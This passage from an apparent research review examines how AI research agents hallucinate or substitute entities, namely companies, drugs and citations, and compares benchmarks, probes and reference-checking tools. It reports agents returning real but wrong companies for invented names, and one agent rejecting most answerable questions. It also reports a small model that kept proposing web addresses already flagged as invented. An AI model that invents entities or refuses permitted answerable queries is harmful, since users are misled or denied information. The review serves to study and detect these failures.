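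An AI judge compared a sample of the systems' claims with the pages they cited. It counted a claim as wrong if it was about a company other than the one in the question.

| Measure | Keyword search | Web search | Konexium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported, averaged per query | 98% | 98% | 68% |
| Answerable fields about named companies that it filled correctly | 63% | 78% | 0% |
| Made-up names for which it reported a company | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
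| Blank fields that were rightly blank | 73% | 85% | 52% |
| Requested companies returned with a supported sector (list queries) | 62% | 67% | 67% |

Konexium did about as well as the simple systems at returning companies in the right sector, but it never correctly answered a question about a named company. It started no research on 45 of the 66 queries about named companies. On the other 21 it ran a general search, and in 20 of those it reported companies nobody had asked about. For the made-up "Benue Crestline Agro Industries Ltd", it returned 17 firms that offered services such as consulting, outsourcing or company registration. Gibba and colleagues suggest that it took the question of whether a firm was "registered and operating in Nigeria" as a request for firms that offer such services.

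The simple systems made far fewer errors, and those errors were mostly distortions and mix-ups between similar names. In a sample of 19, six gave the wrong city, for example by using the location of a factory or a job advertisement. Five confused companies on directory pages. For example, an answer about "Dana Pharmaceuticals" cited a list containing Dana Drugs Limited. Another five cited the same page, which was no longer available when the judge tried to open it.

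### Why the verification gates did not help

Konexium's gates assessed each candidate company, but nothing compared the candidates with the name in the question, so a real Nigerian consultancy could pass because it was a real Nigerian company. The gates could catch a fabricated company and still let through every real company substituted for the right one. The simple systems avoided most of this problem because they gave the model the original question alongside the search results.

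Konexium left the other 19 made-up names blank without searching for them, so those blanks are not evidence of caution. It had no function for verifying a single company, and it started no research on 26 of the 42 real ones either. Its blanks were right 52% of the time, but a system that left every field blank would have been right 47% of the time, because 47% of the fields had no answer to find.

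### How much weight the test can bear

Gibba and colleagues tried to validate the AI judge against people, and the attempt failed. Two annotators, working together, labelled 102 claims and agreed with the judge on 76 of them. That sounds respectable, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was −0.04:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators gave 95% of the rows the same label, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 75% of the claims, which is close to the actual rate. They also mislabelled two of the five test rows with known answers and quoted no evidence, although the instructions required it.

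In 18 of the 26 disputed cases, the annotators missed a substitution. Applying the written rule to their labels raises kappa to 0.78, but that replaces their judgement with the rule. A second AI judge agreed with the first almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94), though the two models may share biases.

Konexium's precision therefore depends heavily on the rule. Of Konexium's claims that people labelled, 50% were correct under the rule, compared with 97% when judged only on whether the page supports them. The finding about made-up companies is more robust, because anyone can see that the names in the answer differ from the name in the question.

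A more serious limit is that the test covers only one unreleased agent and one model. Konexium's failure came largely from a missing function, so it is weak evidence about commercial research agents. (The first author founded Konexium, but that interest would favour a better result.) The simple systems made no errors, but they were tested on only 24 names. A system that gave details for 12% of made-up companies would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 24.

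The observed failure was substitution, but the test was unlikely to detect invention. A question about a made-up company shows only whether a system accepts a false name from the user. The list queries could have shown whether a system invents names itself, but the judge examined only the first company in each list. Invented names are more likely further down, since the models that Ivgi and colleagues tested tended to give true answers before false ones.

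### Drug searches after the easy names run out

Biotech investors trying to find every drug in development for a disease face a problem much like the distributor's. The same drug may have a development code, a generic name and several brand names, and its maker may have announced it only in Chinese or Korean.

*LLM-Based Agents for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova et al., 2025) tested agents on 50 diseases, using lists of competing drugs that experts had compiled for an investment fund. The paper's own agent found 83% of the listed drugs and OpenAI Deep Research found 65%. Many of these drugs were well known, since OpenAI's o3-pro found 67% without web search.

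They then removed the diseases on which o3-pro had done well, and recall fell, most steeply for models without search. Part of that drop was inevitable, because choosing cases where o3-pro failed guarantees a low score for o3-pro and probably for similar models. The comparison among systems with search is more informative. As the cases got harder, agents that searched repeatedly increased their lead over models that searched in a single pass.

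A second agent, the validator, searches the web for evidence on each proposed drug and removes those that don't qualify. Against expert labels, it had a precision of 90.4% and a recall of 85.7%. If these figures treat genuine competitors as the positive cases, the validator discards about one in seven of them.

Vinogradov and colleagues say the validator suppresses hallucinations, but they designed its negative examples to be near-misses, such as drugs for a related disease or abandoned programmes. Most of these are real but don't qualify, so the scores don't show how well the validator catches invented drugs.

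Much the same team made the task harder in a second study, *Hunt Globally* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues, 2026). They started from drugs reported in regional news, often in languages other than English, and for each drug wrote a query that it satisfied. This avoids a common bias, because an answer list compiled by searching contains only what searches can find. Recall below is the share of queries for which a system found that one known drug, while precision is calculated over every drug it returned.

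| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bioptic Agent (the team's own) | 73.0% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 63.6% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 54.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Exa Websets | 18.2% | 51.5% |

The test had only 22 queries, so the gap between the first two systems is about two drugs. The large gaps in precision are better evidence that the team's validation steps help, although the team tested its own product with its own AI grader.

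In this study, Vinogradov and colleagues also tested something close to web search with a growing exclusion list. They ran GPT-5.2 and an OpenAI research agent in a loop, each time listing the drugs already found and asking only for new ones. Both levelled off early, which the team attributes to repeated visits to similar sources. Their own agent, which also used GPT-5.2, kept improving for longer. It divided the search into narrower ones by region, type of drug or kind of document, and worked in both English and Chinese.

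The study doesn't show whether the loops began to invent drugs as they ran out of new ones, because its precision figures count an invented drug and a real drug for the wrong disease as the same error.

### Requiring a quote for every claim

A stricter design accepts a claim only if the agent can quote text that supports it. Duran, Tobler and Vallières (2026) used this rule in *Every Edge Needs a Quote* to map which hospitals and clinics use each of 61 healthcare software products, and which other products each one connects to. One model proposed relationships, each with a quote. Ordinary software checked that the quote was on the page, and further model calls judged whether it supported the relationship.

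The system kept 3,632 of 6,428 proposals, and 94% of those it kept were correct. It kept 71% of the correct proposals. These figures rely on AI verdicts that a second model rechecked, with only a partial human review.

The software's fixed checks looked for the quote on the page and for faults such as a person's name in place of an organisation's, but they removed only 78 of the 1,615 incorrect proposals. The models that judged meaning removed 1,320, though their judgments could be inconsistent. In one case, the same testimonial from the same practice administrator appeared on several partner pages, each time under a different company's name. A model accepted three of these pages as evidence and rejected a fourth.

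For the distributor, requiring a quote from a source should block names that come only from a model's memory, but it won't block false information published on a page. Duran and colleagues had to bar their search agent from three aggregator sites, which collect information from elsewhere, because the sites had produced fabricated relationships. A genuine quote can also be out of date, since a page may still list a customer that left years ago.

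The rule also reduces coverage. The only proof for 239 customers was on pages outside the vendor's site, and the search agent found proof for just 88 of them.

### A different list each time

Even a well-designed agent may return different companies when someone repeats the request. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and the United States. Two answers from the same system to the same question had different first items 32% of the time.

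They measured the overlap between lists with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists. The average was 0.60, which is the score for two lists of eight firms with six in common (6 ÷ 10). In AfriBizClaims, the web-search system's company lists scored 0.80 across two runs and Konexium's scored 0.36, though the questions were different.

Different search results explain only part of this variation. Even when two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists often differed. Variation can also start when a model reads a page. Duran and colleagues made three identical extraction requests on one page and got 1, 39 and 2 relationships.

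Merging several runs finds more real firms, but it can also raise the share of false ones. Suppose three runs each return the same seven real hauliers and a different invented one. Merging the lists raises the share of false names from one in eight to three in ten. Keeping only names that recur would remove the three invented ones, but also any real but obscure haulier that appeared just once. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, and a model can repeat a false name as consistently as a true one.

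### Few measurements of wholly invented companies

Researchers have known for years that language models produce unfamiliar company names, but few have counted how many are false. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found 1,499 names in generated text that were absent from the models' training data. Of these, 206 were names of companies, products or organisations, though some may have been real. A ChatGPT prompt in *CompanyKG* (2023) for finding a company's competitors included the instruction "Make sure they are real companies."

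*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this directly. The researchers had language models make up names for businesses, events and products, and used a search engine to confirm that none existed. Each of three test sets had 650 names, including 300 businesses such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The researchers then asked 13 models to describe what each name referred to, without using search. The share of names that a model treated as real ranged from 2% for Llama 3.1 405B to 78% for Mistral 7B, and was 19% for GPT-4o.

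These models are now old, and the main figures combine businesses with events and products. Bang and colleagues also compared well-known and little-known places, which might have shown whether obscurity affects hallucination. But their account contradicts itself. It reports the lowest error rate for moderately well-known places, then explains why models hallucinate more about them.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a larger test, with more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names, including festivals, conferences and elections, but it has no category for companies. Six fairly small open models treated the terms and names as real in 16% of answers when asked directly whether they existed, and in 33% when asked what they meant. Asking for a haulier's fleet size may therefore be riskier than first asking whether the haulier exists.

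Jung and Gonen counted a name as non-existent if it never appeared in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. That is reasonable for an election, which normally gets written about a lot, but a small haulier could be running 14 lorries and still not appear in the collection.

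## How can one check that a named thing exists?

The best check is to look for the thing in records outside the model. These records can confirm that a small haulier, for example, is real, but they seldom prove that one is invented, because searches often fail to find obscure firms that exist. Signals inside the model are quicker to use, but they mainly show whether the model has learned a name, and models learn the names of few small hauliers.

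### Asking the same model again

An early idea was to question the model that produced the name. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models each produce 1,000 titles of works on computer science. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. By this test, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles.

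They then asked each model two questions about each title it had generated. The direct question was whether the work exists, and the score was the share of "yes" answers out of ten. The indirect question was who wrote it. The model answered this in three separate conversations, and the score was how closely the lists of authors agreed, since invented answers are less likely to match. For GPT-4, both questions separated real titles from invented ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.88 (0.5 is chance). They worked much less well for the smallest models.

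The indirect question fails when a model repeats a mistake. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three conversations it named the authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. If a model gives one particular false answer 90% of the time, the chance that it gives that answer three times in a row is 0.9³, or 73%. An invented haulier named after a large logistics group could also pass, because the model might give the group's head office every time.

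Real but obscure things can also fail the test. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model could produce a real title but not name its authors. If a model places a real haulier in three different towns, its answers look just like those about an invented one.

### Measuring doubt while the model writes

A model's own probabilities are another signal, because a low probability might indicate a guess. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested this on HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as dates and place names, and labelled 15% of them as hallucinated.

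The simplest score is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in a unit. With probabilities from the open model Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was only 0.57. At the best cut-off, 18% of the flagged units were hallucinated, hardly more than the 15% expected from flagging units at random. The best of the five scores, Focus, reached 0.78. It concentrates on names and other informative words, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries forward uncertainty from earlier words. At its best cut-off, it flagged 66% of the hallucinated units, but 62% of the units it flagged were not hallucinated.

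These results may understate how useful ChatGPT's own probabilities would be, because the ones tested came from other models. A more basic problem is that a true name can be improbable because many other names would also fit. In the earlier example, a model gave the invented Polarvant Haulage a probability of 0.01. It could easily give a real haulier 0.001, since dozens of real firms could fill the same place. Focus also flagged correct names, including the film title *A Bronx Tale*.

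Probes do better by reading the model's internal activity, which includes signals of whether it recognises a name. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained small classifiers to give each token a score between 0 and 1 as the model writes it:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the token near the end of the network, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens. To get training examples, the team had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the entities in thousands of answers and label each entity as supported or not.

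On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also makes small changes to the model reached 0.90. The comparison method, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, reached 0.71. When the better probe is set to wrongly flag 10% of real entities, it catches about 70% of the hallucinated ones.

The training labels are a particular concern for obscure subjects because Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated when Claude found too little information to decide. A probe may therefore learn to flag real firms that have little presence online. In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of them but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

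A probe can also miss errors made entirely of real parts. If an agent returns Oskerra Road Lines in place of Oskerra Reefer Lines, there is no invented name to detect, because Oskerra Road Lines is a real firm. Using a probe to make the model decline to answer also loses correct answers. In a test on short factual questions, about half of them were lost when hallucinations were meaningfully reduced.

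The distributor can't attach a probe to a commercial agent, but could pass the agent's finished text through an open model that has one. Probes worked nearly as well on other models' text as on their own model's. But a probe reflects what a model learned in training, so if an agent correctly copies an unfamiliar name from a transport register, only the register can confirm it.

### Five checks against outside records

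An outside check should cover both the name and everything attached to it. Each step below catches an error that other steps can miss.

| Step | What to do for a haulier | Error it mainly catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the identifier | Find the company number in the official register | Fabrication with a made-up number | An invented firm with another firm's number |
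| Match the details | Compare the name, town and other registered facts | Distortion, and fabrication with a borrowed number | Errors in facts the register doesn't hold, such as fleet size |
| Open the page | Load the cited web address | An invented web page | A working page about something else |
| Confirm the entity | Compare the firm on the page with the row and the original request | Substitution | A real firm in the wrong trade |
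| Find the deciding sentence | Locate the words that show the firm meets each condition | Real but does not qualify | A false or outdated page |

For a scholarly article, the identifier is usually a DOI. For a company, it may be a national registration number or a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that anyone can look up in a free international database. The last two characters are check digits, so a random code has about a 1% chance of passing this check. Companies need this identifier mainly for financial trading, so few small hauliers have one. National company numbers often run in sequence, so an invented one may well belong to another firm.

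A working identifier is weak evidence that a reference is real until someone compares the reference's details with those of the paper it leads to. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* had the correct title, conference and DOI of a real paper, but credited it to three prominent scholars who didn't write it. The audit found 30 hallucinated references, of which 13 were wholly invented and 17 combined a real title with false details. All 17 had at least some invented author names, so author names are especially worth checking.

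Matching names automatically is harder than it sounds. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, compared the titles of cited papers with database records using a common measure:

similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed ÷ length of the longer title)

Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between company names can match two separate firms or miss two versions of the same firm's name. "Oskerra Freight East" and "Oskerra Freight West" could be separate firms, but they score 0.90 because only two of their 20 characters differ. "Brennik Cold Haulage" and "Brennik Cold Haulage Limited" score only 0.71, although they are the same firm. Software should remove endings such as "Limited" before comparing names, and should treat a similar name only as a reason to compare the address and company number.

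The fourth step is to compare the result with the original request. The African company-research agent described earlier had verification gates, but they never compared the companies it found with the one in the question. The checker should note which firm the agent was looking for, which firm it reported and which firm the page describes, and confirm that all three are the same.

For the fifth step, the deciding sentence for a haulier might be "We deliver chilled and frozen food throughout the north." A sentence about building refrigerated trailers would rule out Lumsoe Trailers. Ordinary software can check that the quoted words are on the page, but a person or a model has to judge what they show. Software should also compare each firm's company number and former names with the distributor's list of 22, because no sentence is likely to show that a firm is absent from that list.

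Large audits can automate part of this procedure. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central. Software retrieved the official record for each reference with an identifier and compared it with the details in the paper. It filtered out likely false alarms, searched four databases for the remaining mismatches, and counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases had the work. This rule avoids many false accusations, but it would accept the reference with the three wrong authors, because the databases contain its title.

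### Testing web addresses

Opening every cited page by hand takes time, so Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, a short program based on the archive test described earlier. It labels each address "live", "dead" (missing but archived) or "likely hallucinated" (missing and never archived). If it can't tell, such as when the request times out or the site blocks automated visitors, it labels the address "unknown".

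They let three models use the program while answering 435 questions, so the models could replace bad addresses before finishing. The last two columns below cover all the addresses each model proposed.

| Model | Unreachable without the tool | Unreachable with the tool | Confirmed live | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 78.0% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 88.9% | 10.3% |
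| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 79.3% | 20.2% |

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that more than 99% of the remaining addresses work, because between a tenth and a fifth of the proposed addresses stayed undetermined. In the browser recheck described earlier, 11% of such addresses were dead. At that rate, if 20% of all addresses were undetermined, about 2% of all addresses would be both undetermined and dead.

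The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. Having ordinary software remove flagged addresses would be safer than relying on the model to do so.

The program checks only whether a page loads. A model could replace an invented address with a working page about another firm, and the correction would still count as a success. Some websites also send visitors to the home page when an address doesn't exist, so an invented address can appear live.

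### Tools that check references

Scholarly works are better recorded than small companies, and several free tools now search those records automatically. *Hallucination Detector* uses a language model to split each reference into title, authors, venue and year. It then finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar, an index of over 200 million works, and scores how well each field matches.

Asking a model whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for looking it up. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that GPT-5.2 caught many forged references in one test but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate ones.

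In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) checked 104 references by hand and then used them to compare five tools. Of these references, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from nonexistent works to wrong authors or DOIs. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Where it looks | Problems caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Flags that were right |
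|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Five databases, then a web search | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | At least nine sources, including PubMed | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Local copies of ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but about half of its flags were wrong. HalRef did no better than chance, flagging 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones. It is designed for papers in the format of computational linguistics conferences, which may have hurt its results. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document.

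People may still choose a tool for its convenience. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that returns results within seconds. The tool in *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) runs offline on an ordinary laptop, which could suit reviewers handling confidential papers, but it missed nearly half of the problems.

Comparisons between checking tools also depend on what counts as a problem. A tool that reports every small discrepancy will produce many more flags than one that reports only serious errors, and most of them will be about real works. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used RefChecker to find only nonexistent works and seriously wrong author lists, and deliberately ignored differences in year or venue. One of its scans cost about four cents per paper.

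False alarms often come from the records or the software that reads them. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the database. The most common cause, in 229 cases, was that the database had garbled a reference that was correct in the published paper. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

### Why most flagged items can be real

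Even a check that catches nearly every invented entity can be wrong about most of the entities it flags. Suppose an agent collects the names of 1,000 companies, of which 100 are invented and 900 are real but obscure. A search of several registers and directories fails to find 95 of the invented companies and 270 (30%) of the real ones. The search therefore flags 365 companies, of which only 95 (26%) are invented.

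The result depends on three quantities:

invented share of flagged items = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × m)

b is the share of all candidates that are invented, h is the share of invented candidates that the check flags, and m is the share of real candidates that the check fails to find. The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Case, out of 1,000 candidates | Invented and flagged | Real and flagged | Invented share of flagged items |
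|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| The check flags every invented firm | 100 | 270 | 27% |
| The check fails to find only 5% of real firms | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Only 10 of the 1,000 candidates are invented | 9.5 | 297 | 3% |

Finding more of the real firms helps a great deal, while catching the last five invented firms makes almost no difference. The search is also much better at confirming firms than at rejecting them. Of the 635 candidates it finds, 630 (99%) are real. But if the distributor deleted every candidate the search didn't find, it would also delete 270 real hauliers.

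Audits of references have also confirmed only a small share of suspected fabrications. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 (6%) were invented. Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 papers containing at least one reference that their software couldn't match, and confirmed an invented reference in 295 (10%).

Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference in only 5% of papers with one unmatched reference, but in 61% of those with four and in all ten of those with nine or more. Reading errors seldom spoil several references in a row, so a cluster of unmatched references is more suspicious than a single one. A company list may be suspicious for the same reason if several neighbouring entries appear in no register.

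İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, corrected his own first audit of 50 AI survey papers, which had found that 17% of the citations were "phantoms". When he checked them again, none of the 939 was fabricated. Among other faults, his software had sometimes copied extra text into the DOI, so the lookup failed.

The new audit read the reference lists from the papers' source files and never treated a failed lookup as proof that a work didn't exist. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine were in papers from which İlter's first audit had extracted no citations. Nine of the 13 attached invented authors to the subject of a real work, and automatic author comparison flagged only two of those. The first audit had raised hundreds of false alarms and missed the real fabrications.

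The remedy is to keep "not found" as a separate label. "Confirmed" should mean that a reliable record matches the entity, and "contradicted" should mean that a reliable record rules it out. Everything else should be labelled "not found", with a list of the places searched. A person can then decide whether a candidate is worth a phone call.

A checker usually needs a complete list to show that an entry is false. One reference in *Testing Our Foundations* was listed as starting on page 974 of a conference volume, but no paper in that volume starts there. Likewise, if every haulier needs a licence and the public licence register is complete, a firm missing from the register is either invented or unlicensed, and the distributor can reject it either way. A firm missing from a trade association's member list may still be real, because firms don't have to join.

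Searching a second source can shrink the "not found" group. If the second source lists two-thirds of the 270 real hauliers missing from the first and none of the 95 invented ones, 185 candidates remain, and 51% of them are invented. This works only if the second source doesn't also list the invented hauliers.

### When the records contain inventions

Some fabricated papers appear in search indexes. Sakai and colleagues checked a reference to a paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly published at the ACL conference in 2024. The conference published no such paper, nor any matching one by the listed authors. Yet Google Scholar had an entry for it, and other papers cited it. Someone who looked up only the title would have concluded that the paper existed.

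A search system can have an entry for a paper that doesn't exist because, as the online magazine Information Matters explains, these systems also record works listed in other papers' references. If an author cites an invented paper, the index can create an entry for it, which another author may then find and cite. Xu and colleagues warn that such citations also distort measures of research impact, which count the invented paper as real.

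Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a nonexistent work with 43 citations in Google Scholar and points out that references to nonexistent works appeared before people used language models. The work's entry carried the label "CITATION", which Google Scholar gives to works it has found only as references in other papers. Many real books and older articles have the same label, so it is a reason to look for the original but does not prove that the work was invented.

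Even finding a full document isn't always enough. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes 15 fake papers on the preprint server SSRN, whose listed authors did not exist. Each paper had a working page, which urlhealth would presumably have labelled live. One investigator exposed the papers by searching for distinctive phrases, which led him to the earlier work they were plagiarised from.

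Counting independent origins is better than counting search results. Five business directories that copied the same false entry are one piece of evidence, and an AI-written article based on them adds no further evidence. For a paper, the best evidence is the publisher's own page or the conference's official list of papers. For a haulier, it is an official filing or licence, preferably with evidence that the firm operates, since a registered company may never have owned a lorry. A customer's public contract or a roadside inspection record would help show that it operates, because neither depends on the firm's website or a directory.

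## How should research agents be tested on obscure subjects?

Existing tests each cover part of the problem. Some use questions about things that don't exist, others require complete lists, and one uses difficult searches built around little-known subjects. None of the tests below separately varies how obscure the subject is, how many known answers are excluded and how many results are requested, so they can't show which of these factors leads an agent to invent names.

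### Questions with no answer

DeepHalluBench, a test by Zhan and colleagues, has 100 difficult queries. Fifty ask for a report. The other 50 each have one correct response, and for 25 of these the correct response is that no answer exists. The researchers made those 25 by changing one condition of a solvable question, such as a date, so that nothing met all the conditions. They then checked each one by hand.

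The test scores the whole search path as well as the final report. Software splits each run into single claims. If the cited pages don't support a claim, the software checks everything else the agent retrieved. The claim counts as a misattribution if another page supports it, and as a fabrication if none does. By this rule, between 10% and 15% of claims were fabrications, depending on the agent. But the rule doesn't check whether an entity exists, so a real haulier that the model recalled from memory could count as a fabrication, and an invented one copied from a false page would not.

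When scoring the path, Zhan and colleagues also grouped retrieved passages with similar content. Agents ignored 84% of the small groups, compared with 74% of large groups of similar relevance. An obscure haulier that appears on only one page would probably fall into a small group, so an agent may overlook it even after finding the page.

The table covers the 50 questions with a definite response. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

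| Agent | Answerable, answered correctly | Unanswerable, rejected | Answerable, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 16% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 28% |

Salesforce's agent has the highest overall score, 40%, although it answered no question correctly. It rejected answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rate, so it wasn't telling them apart. If only one question in ten had been unanswerable, it would have scored 8% and OpenAI's agent 28%. Zhan and colleagues say only OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents distinguished the two kinds, but Perplexity's agent rejected answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. The test had 25 questions of each kind, so small differences in the table mean little.

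These rates also come from unusually hard cases. The researchers chose the other 75 queries because two open-source agents hallucinated most on them. They didn't record how obscure each subject was.

### Reports and names that do not exist

A more direct test is to ask about something invented. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Evidence*, put 296 questions to 16 AI systems. In one task, the researchers asked for the core arguments of a nonexistent report from a respected institution, such as a Goldman Sachs report on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation. The correct response is to say that no such report exists. The table shows how often systems from five model families gave that response.

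| Model family | Reasoning model | Model with search | Deep research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95.7% | 52.2% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI | 60.9% | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude | 47.8% | 47.8% | not tested |
| Doubao | 34.8% | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini | 30.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

In four of the five families, the systems built to search did worse than the reasoning model. Perhaps a search for the invented report returns real pages about the institution or the topic, and the agent treats them as confirmation that the report exists. The comparison is rough because some systems were web products and others were models accessed through an API, sometimes in different versions. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 23 questions. Grok's deep research agent scored 82.6%, so searching doesn't necessarily lead an agent to accept invented reports.

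In another task, the reports were real but some lacked the requested figure. For example, a question might ask for the largest holding's size in five fund companies' quarterly reports when only some of the reports give it. All 16 systems scored 0%. Scoring was all or nothing, so any mistake would fail a question, and the systems may not always have invented the missing figure. Still, the result suggests that a test of company research should include missing fields as well as missing companies.

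The invented reports had deliberately absurd topics, which may make them easier to reject than a plausible small haulage company. The choice of name made a large difference in HalluLens, the test in which Bang and colleagues asked about made-up businesses. They made a second set of 8,000 names by mixing words from the real names of species and medicines, then checked the new names against databases of real species and medicines. All 13 of the older models tested accepted these names more often than those of the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real, compared with 19% of the others. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 60% and 13%.

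The subjects differ too, so the mixing may not explain the whole gap. But that explanation fits the evidence that familiar parts can make a model answer when it should decline. Some made-up hauliers should therefore have names that combine words from real firms' names, and others should have names built from ordinary trade words.

Bang and colleagues generate new names for each round of testing because models could be trained on a published list. They also found that models often recognise names they invented themselves, so they had two models propose names and a third combine them.

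A test that uses made-up names should also ask about real ones, because a model can avoid accepting made-up names by declining most questions. In HalluLens, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 7% of invented businesses, events and products as real, but in another part of the benchmark it declined 83% of questions that had answers in Wikipedia. GPT-4o declined 4% of those questions.

### Complete lists and hard searches

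Neither kind of test shows what happens when an agent has to compile a list. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, wrote 900 prompts, many of which ask for every item that meets certain conditions. They report precision, recall and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They also report how often an agent found every correct item but added at least one wrong one, which they consider hedging. The last column below is calculated from their January 2026 figures.

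| Agent | Complete list, no extras | Complete list with extras | Share of complete lists with extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 11% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 21% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 1.9% | 13% |

The measure misses padding in incomplete lists. Claude 4.5 Haiku seldom found every correct item, so it seems to pad very little. When it did find them all, it added extras about as often as the leading agent.

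For the distributor, a bigger gap is that the scoring penalizes all extra items equally. Gupta and colleagues give examples such as Pluto in a list of planets and Vermont in a list of states bordering Maine. Both are real but don't qualify, and an invented planet would have lowered the score by the same amount. Every prompt also has an answer, so an agent never gains by saying that nothing qualifies.

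Gupta and colleagues could know every correct item because the prompts draw largely on fixed, published sources such as World Bank tables. Three reviewers also researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. It is much harder to be that certain about small hauliers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the 544 questions in *LoHoSearch* from a network of 7.6 million Wikipedia articles, choosing obscure subjects that few other articles link to. They argue that people who write questions choose things they already know, which makes the questions too easy. Scores on BrowseComp, an earlier test written by people, rose from 30% to over 90% in about ten months.

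One type of question gives three clues that identify a single subject only when combined. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, got 34.7% right, and the next best got 16.0%. Having the agent check every clue before answering helped, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 12.4% to 16.8% with one method of managing a long search.

A low score on LoHoSearch doesn't isolate the effect of obscurity, because the questions also combine many conditions. Zhao and colleagues made the set harder still by removing questions that a DeepSeek agent could answer repeatedly. They don't separate wrong answers that name real things from those that name invented ones. Every subject in the set has a Wikipedia article, but few of the distributor's hauliers would have one.

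### A test for requests like the distributor's

An evaluator could combine the strengths of these tests. A trade with a complete public licence register is the best place to start, because the evaluator then knows how many firms qualify.

The next step is to count the web pages that mention each firm and sort the firms into bands, such as 1 to 3 pages, 4 to 30, 31 to 300 and more than 300. The test should include the same number of firms from each band, or there may be too few famous firms to compare. Firms that no web page mentions belong in a separate group, since an agent that can only search the web has no fair chance of finding them.

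The evaluator then has to separate the effect of exclusions from the effect of asking for too many results. In the distributor's request, the two change together, because each excluded firm also leaves one fewer to find. The design below avoids this by always leaving eight firms to find.

| Firms that qualify | Excluded by name | Left to find | Forced slots if asked for 4 | If asked for 8 | If asked for 16 |
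|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 (50%) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
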